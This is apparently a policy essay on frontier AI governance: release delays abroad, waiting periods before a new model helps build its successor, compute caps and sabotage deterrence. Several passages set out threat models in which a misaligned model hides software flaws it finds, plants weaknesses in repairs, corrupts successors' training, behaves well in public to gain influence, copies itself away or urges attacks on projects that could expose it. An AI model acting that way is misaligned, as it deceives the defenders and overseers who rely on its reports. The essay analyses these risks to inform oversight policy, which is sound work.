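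Defenders outside the United States also face the difficulty that companies sometimes release models later in their countries than in the United States, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research institute GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law.

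Few of these delays put European defenders far behind. The UK never had to wait for the model at the top of the ECI. The EU waited 71 days for the website version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, but European developers could build on it immediately. Even if developers had also had to wait 71 days, the delay would have been shorter than the four months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in early 2026.

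American restrictions could now matter more. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any public release in the EU or the UK, but they gave several models, including Mythos, only to selected organisations. On 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

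The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. According to Anthropic, weaker models that were still on sale could identify the same flaws. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Defenders in other countries learned that they could suddenly lose access to their best AI because of a decision they had no say in.

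An executive order from the same month could also formally give the American government first access to the most powerful models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a voluntary arrangement in which officials try these models before any other trusted partner does. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI report, told Euronews (2026) that European policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules. They can reduce the delays that their own laws cause, but they can't make an American company or the American government share a restricted model.

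The think tank CEPS (2026) raises the optimistic possibility that Glasswing could start a norm of sharing dangerous capabilities with defenders before attackers get them. Open-weight developers could follow it too, by giving a model to security teams in many countries a few months before publishing its parameters. But a misaligned AI can attack whichever country or company has the weakest defences, so the norm would protect people much better if the early users included more than the largest companies and America's allies.

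### If the strongest model is the misaligned one

All these programmes are based on the assumption that the danger comes from somebody else's AI. If the model given to defenders is the misaligned one, sharing it doesn't reduce its lead over the best trusted AIs, because it isn't one of them. It may also gain a level of access to defenders' systems that would otherwise take an attacker months to get. For example, Glasswing partners use Mythos to search their most important code, and many also use it to write repairs.

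There is no public evidence that Mythos has abused this position. But a misaligned model could do useful work while withholding some of the flaws it finds. If such a model reported 99% of them, and its reports came to 129,000 (Glasswing's total in October), it would know of about 1,300 flaws that its users didn't. It could also write repairs that introduced new weaknesses. Anthropic requires a person to approve every repair that its code-scanning product suggests, but a reviewer may not notice a weakness that a more capable AI has hidden.

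Defenders can still benefit from a model they don't trust if they can check its work. A reported flaw is fairly easy to check because an engineer can reproduce it. Independent firms did most of the checking of the open-source flaws. Once someone repairs a flaw properly, no attacker can use it, including the model that found it. It is much harder to check a complicated repair or a model's assurance that the rest of the code is safe.

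A second model from a different lineage could search the same code for flaws the first had left out. Microsoft has a tool in which several models look for flaws, debate them and prove that attackers could exploit them. Such a tool would help if at least one of the models were trustworthy and nearly as capable as the best. If none were, defenders could have the strongest model only search for flaws and leave the repairs to people or to an older AI they trust. That would be safer, but it would add work for the people who already can't keep up with the repairs.

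## Slowing the frontier so that defenders' AIs keep up

Sharing the strongest models does little to help defenders who can't trust them. Another way to reduce the lead is to slow the development of the most capable AIs until trusted AIs, and the people who check them, catch up.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to help make it possible to slow frontier development. They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore wanted an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing all the leading developers together. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking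 Machines, also wanted companies to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

### Amodei's waiting period

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown so that work on preventing risks could keep up with AI's capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines possible laws for frontier companies. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Instead, the laws would require a company to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

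Of the proposed measures, a waiting period would affect the lead most directly. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to make future models more capable. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without people intervening or understanding what is happening.

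During the wait, the company would continue its research with an older model. If the new model was misaligned, evaluators would have two or three months to notice before it could pass its goals on to a successor. In *AI 2027*, such a rule would have stopped OpenBrain from immediately putting Agent-4 to work on Agent-5 and given the company's safety researchers more time to investigate the signs of sabotage.

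A law would have to define when the wait starts and what it forbids. In the post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests starting the wait when the developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model. During the wait, the developer could keep training that model but could use it only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, for example to stop an AI that was already causing damage. Without such an exception, the wait could prevent defenders from using their best trusted AI when they most needed it.

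Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. This helps defenders if the model is trustworthy, but a misaligned model would be working on the company's own security from the first day. Anthropic also postponed the main stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

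Most of these measures are voluntary or only proposed. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't impose a delay or let officials stop a training run. In September, the leading companies signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found still no new laws or real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

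On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. The proposal is closer to the absolute view, because it would limit an AI's lead over humans regardless of what other AIs existed. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding.

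### Patel's amendment

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel liked the waiting period but wanted the model to be publicly available during it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published on 2 December 2026, he proposed that no model may help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Companies could take as long as they needed to prepare safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse some requests. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable was also available to the public.

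Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for AI research. If a company's monitoring can't catch a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, it probably can't catch a group of AIs corrupting their successors' training data either. The second failure would be worse, because the successors could do everything their predecessors could and more.

Mills reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that their companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some want to keep such models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That supports Patel's view that secrecy is no substitute for alignment, though it doesn't commit Anthropic to releasing a model before using it for research.

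Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen. The same delay before release will mean a larger difference in capability as progress speeds up, and he thinks the delays will also get longer. Preparing a model for the public takes legal work, new safeguards and extra training for everyday jobs such as making slides, none of which helps a company automate its research. Releases could also provoke a backlash if each one put more people out of work. A company that expects to reach superintelligence soon also has less reason to care about revenue from its present models.

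Anthropic's recent decisions show how this could happen even with good intentions. Parekh reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. Because its voluntary wait lasts only 14 days, Anthropic could use an unreleased model for AI research for about five and a half months of a six-month pause. Amodei's longer wait would reduce this to three or four months, and Patel's amendment would reduce it to zero.

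Patel gives other reasons for releasing models early. Companies could learn from problems that users find, and the public and governments would see what was coming. A leading company would also find it harder to gain a dangerous amount of power in secret.

### How far ahead a secret model could get

Slowing every developer equally doesn't shorten a lead measured in months, but it makes each month worth less. The rules differ more when a company keeps its models secret. Suppose that each new model represents six months of progress at today's pace, and that a company does research 1.5 times as fast with each model as with the one before. It has just finished a model one generation ahead of the best public one, which it has been using for research at today's pace. It then releases nothing, and no other company releases anything better. The table shows how many generations ahead of the public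 its best model would be:

| Rule | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 14-day wait | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 60-day wait | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 90-day wait | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patel's amendment | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After six months, the rules have made no difference to the number of finished models. After 11 months, the secret model's lead is 42 months of today's progress with no rule, 18 with a 90-day wait and 12 with Patel's amendment. A 14-day wait seems to matter little until the company could otherwise build a new model every few weeks.

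A wait also limits how often a new model can take over the research, however fast the research goes. A 90-day wait allows this about four times a year, and a 14-day wait allows it 26 times.

Patel's amendment lets the company keep building better models in private, but only with the help of AIs that the public has had for at least 90 days. The secret lead isn't limited to any fixed number of generations, but the company can't use its secret models to build better ones. To speed up its research, it has to release its models. If it releases each one as soon as it is finished, the frontier advances as fast as under a 90-day wait, but the public keeps up with it.

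The table probably exaggerates how fast a company could move without any rule, because training a model takes time no matter how good the researchers are. It also assumes that the public version is as useful as the private one, which might not be true. In Patel's own example, Fable passes suspicious hacking requests to a weaker model, so a company could satisfy his rule without giving defenders the capability that Hugging Face lacked. To help defenders fully, the rule would also have to guarantee verified defenders a version that does their work.

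### How much time a wait buys

Two analyses tested Amodei's proposal using the AI Futures Project's more detailed model of takeoff. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because several generations of models each have to wait. But they are still short, because companies would continue their research with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the one waiting.

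Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay an AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This estimate assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he called generous. He put the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

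In September, Amodei had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Neither analysis suggests that the wait he proposed would add that much time. Four extra months would still give developers more time to fix software flaws, but wouldn't be nearly enough to put air filters in most of the world's buildings.

Longer waits would do more. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If open-weight models stayed as far behind the frontier as they are today, the best of them would be about as capable as the AIs doing the research. The most capable model would still be ahead of both, but it wouldn't be helping to build its successor, so it couldn't sabotage it that way.

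Governments could also limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping this at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining a cap with a wait, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has a larger effect later. On the relative view, a cap is also attractive because companies could use the computing power it frees to run trusted AIs for customers and safety research.

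### What releasing first could cost

Patel's argument works better for misalignment than for misuse, because a model that is unsafe to release to the public can still be fairly safe to use for research inside the company. For example, a model might have no hidden goals but still be easy for a determined person to trick into designing a pathogen. A few thousand employees with no wish to make one could use it fairly safely, but after a release, anybody could try to get past its safeguards.

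Safeguards do fail. In June, the American government restricted Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards. A similar failure in a model much better at biology could be far more serious, because defenders might need years to build countermeasures. Patel would answer that a company with such a model should withhold it until its safeguards are good enough, and not use it for AI research in the meantime. His rule would then slow the company down, but it would also keep the model from defenders.

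A misaligned model might also behave perfectly during its 90 days in public. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains most of its influence by giving good advice, and millions of satisfied users would help a real AI gain influence the same way. Public use is most likely to expose a model that misbehaves often or carelessly. To catch a more patient one, defenders would need to inspect its internal workings or test it with another AI nearly as capable, which they could do without a general release.

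A release would at least allow more people to run such tests. Outside researchers could compare the model with AIs from other lineages and look for advice that serves the model's own interests. The evaluators in Amodei's plan could do some of this in private, but there would be far fewer of them.

### Rivals that don't wait

An American law wouldn't bind developers in China. According to Parekh, Amodei himself notes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. A wait that delayed American AI by four or five months could use up a large part, perhaps most, of that lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead could last. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

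Others think the United States could slow down without falling behind China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AIs do more of the work, more computing power means more AI researchers and workers. That advantage would survive a short wait, provided that chip export restrictions kept working.

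Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the models they could distil would be less advanced and there would be fewer new methods to steal. This argument is weaker if companies follow Patel's amendment. A public model is easier to distil than a secret one, and making it refuse requests for AI research wouldn't stop developers from training on its other answers. The amendment could keep defenders closer to the frontier, but it would also keep rivals closer, and their AIs might be misaligned.

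A wait could even let a misaligned AI overtake a trusted AI that started ahead. Suppose one company's trusted AI is three months ahead of a rival's misaligned one. If the company follows a rule to wait 90 days at every generation and the rival ignores it, the rival could take the lead. The same could happen if the rule applied only to the most capable model, because followers would face no wait until they reached the frontier.

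How much this matters depends on the offence-defence balance. If attackers have a large advantage, defenders need to stay ahead, and a rule that holds back a trusted leader could be disastrous. But if making an AI trustworthy takes time, as Kokotajlo expects, the leader is more likely to be misaligned. Slowing the frontier would then usually help, provided the rule actually slowed the leader.

Under a more selective approach in Amodei's plan, the government would block models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. This would in principle stop a misaligned lineage and let a trusted one through, but officials would have to tell them apart. Lifland argues that contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is still too weak. For now, he prefers limits on computing power, which inspectors can check without deciding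 which AI is trustworthy.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that protects established companies from competition. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of the rules, while businesses making many small, specialised models can't.

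If the cost of evaluators and audits drove out smaller developers, this would affect the lead as well as prices, because there would be fewer independent lineages and a lower chance that one of them was trustworthy. However, Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. In August he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending.

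A waiting period is also a poor way to protect the leading company, because the company with the best unreleased model loses the most by not using it. Sacks's objection is stronger against expensive audits, especially if a government later extended them to smaller companies. Exempting small developers is also risky, because their models can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

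### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries that can't agree on a slowdown might still try to impose one on each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the building. The threat of sabotage gives each state a reason not to try to dominate the others.

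Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would have reason to sabotage an AI project because its owner could gain power over them or lose control of an AI that threatened everybody. They think states are already able to do this, and want them to make deterrence more stable by agreeing on how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. The plan is a proposed strategy for states, not a treaty or a law.

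Unlike a waiting period, sabotage doesn't require the leader's cooperation. If it worked, no country could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest, and trusted AIs elsewhere might have time to catch up. But rivals would have to notice the danger in time. Satellites can easily spot a new data centre, but a software intelligence explosion could happen inside existing ones within months. Destroying the computers wouldn't help much if somebody, or the AI itself, had already copied the model elsewhere.

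Sabotage is also a poorly targeted way to reduce a misaligned AI's lead, because states would choose targets by how much power a project gave a rival, not by whether its AI was trustworthy. They might destroy the computers running the best trusted AI and leave a misaligned one in the lead. The threat of sabotage deters governments that fear losing their data centres, but it might not deter a misaligned AI that had already spread to other countries. A misaligned AI that advised a government could also recommend an attack on the one project capable of exposing it.
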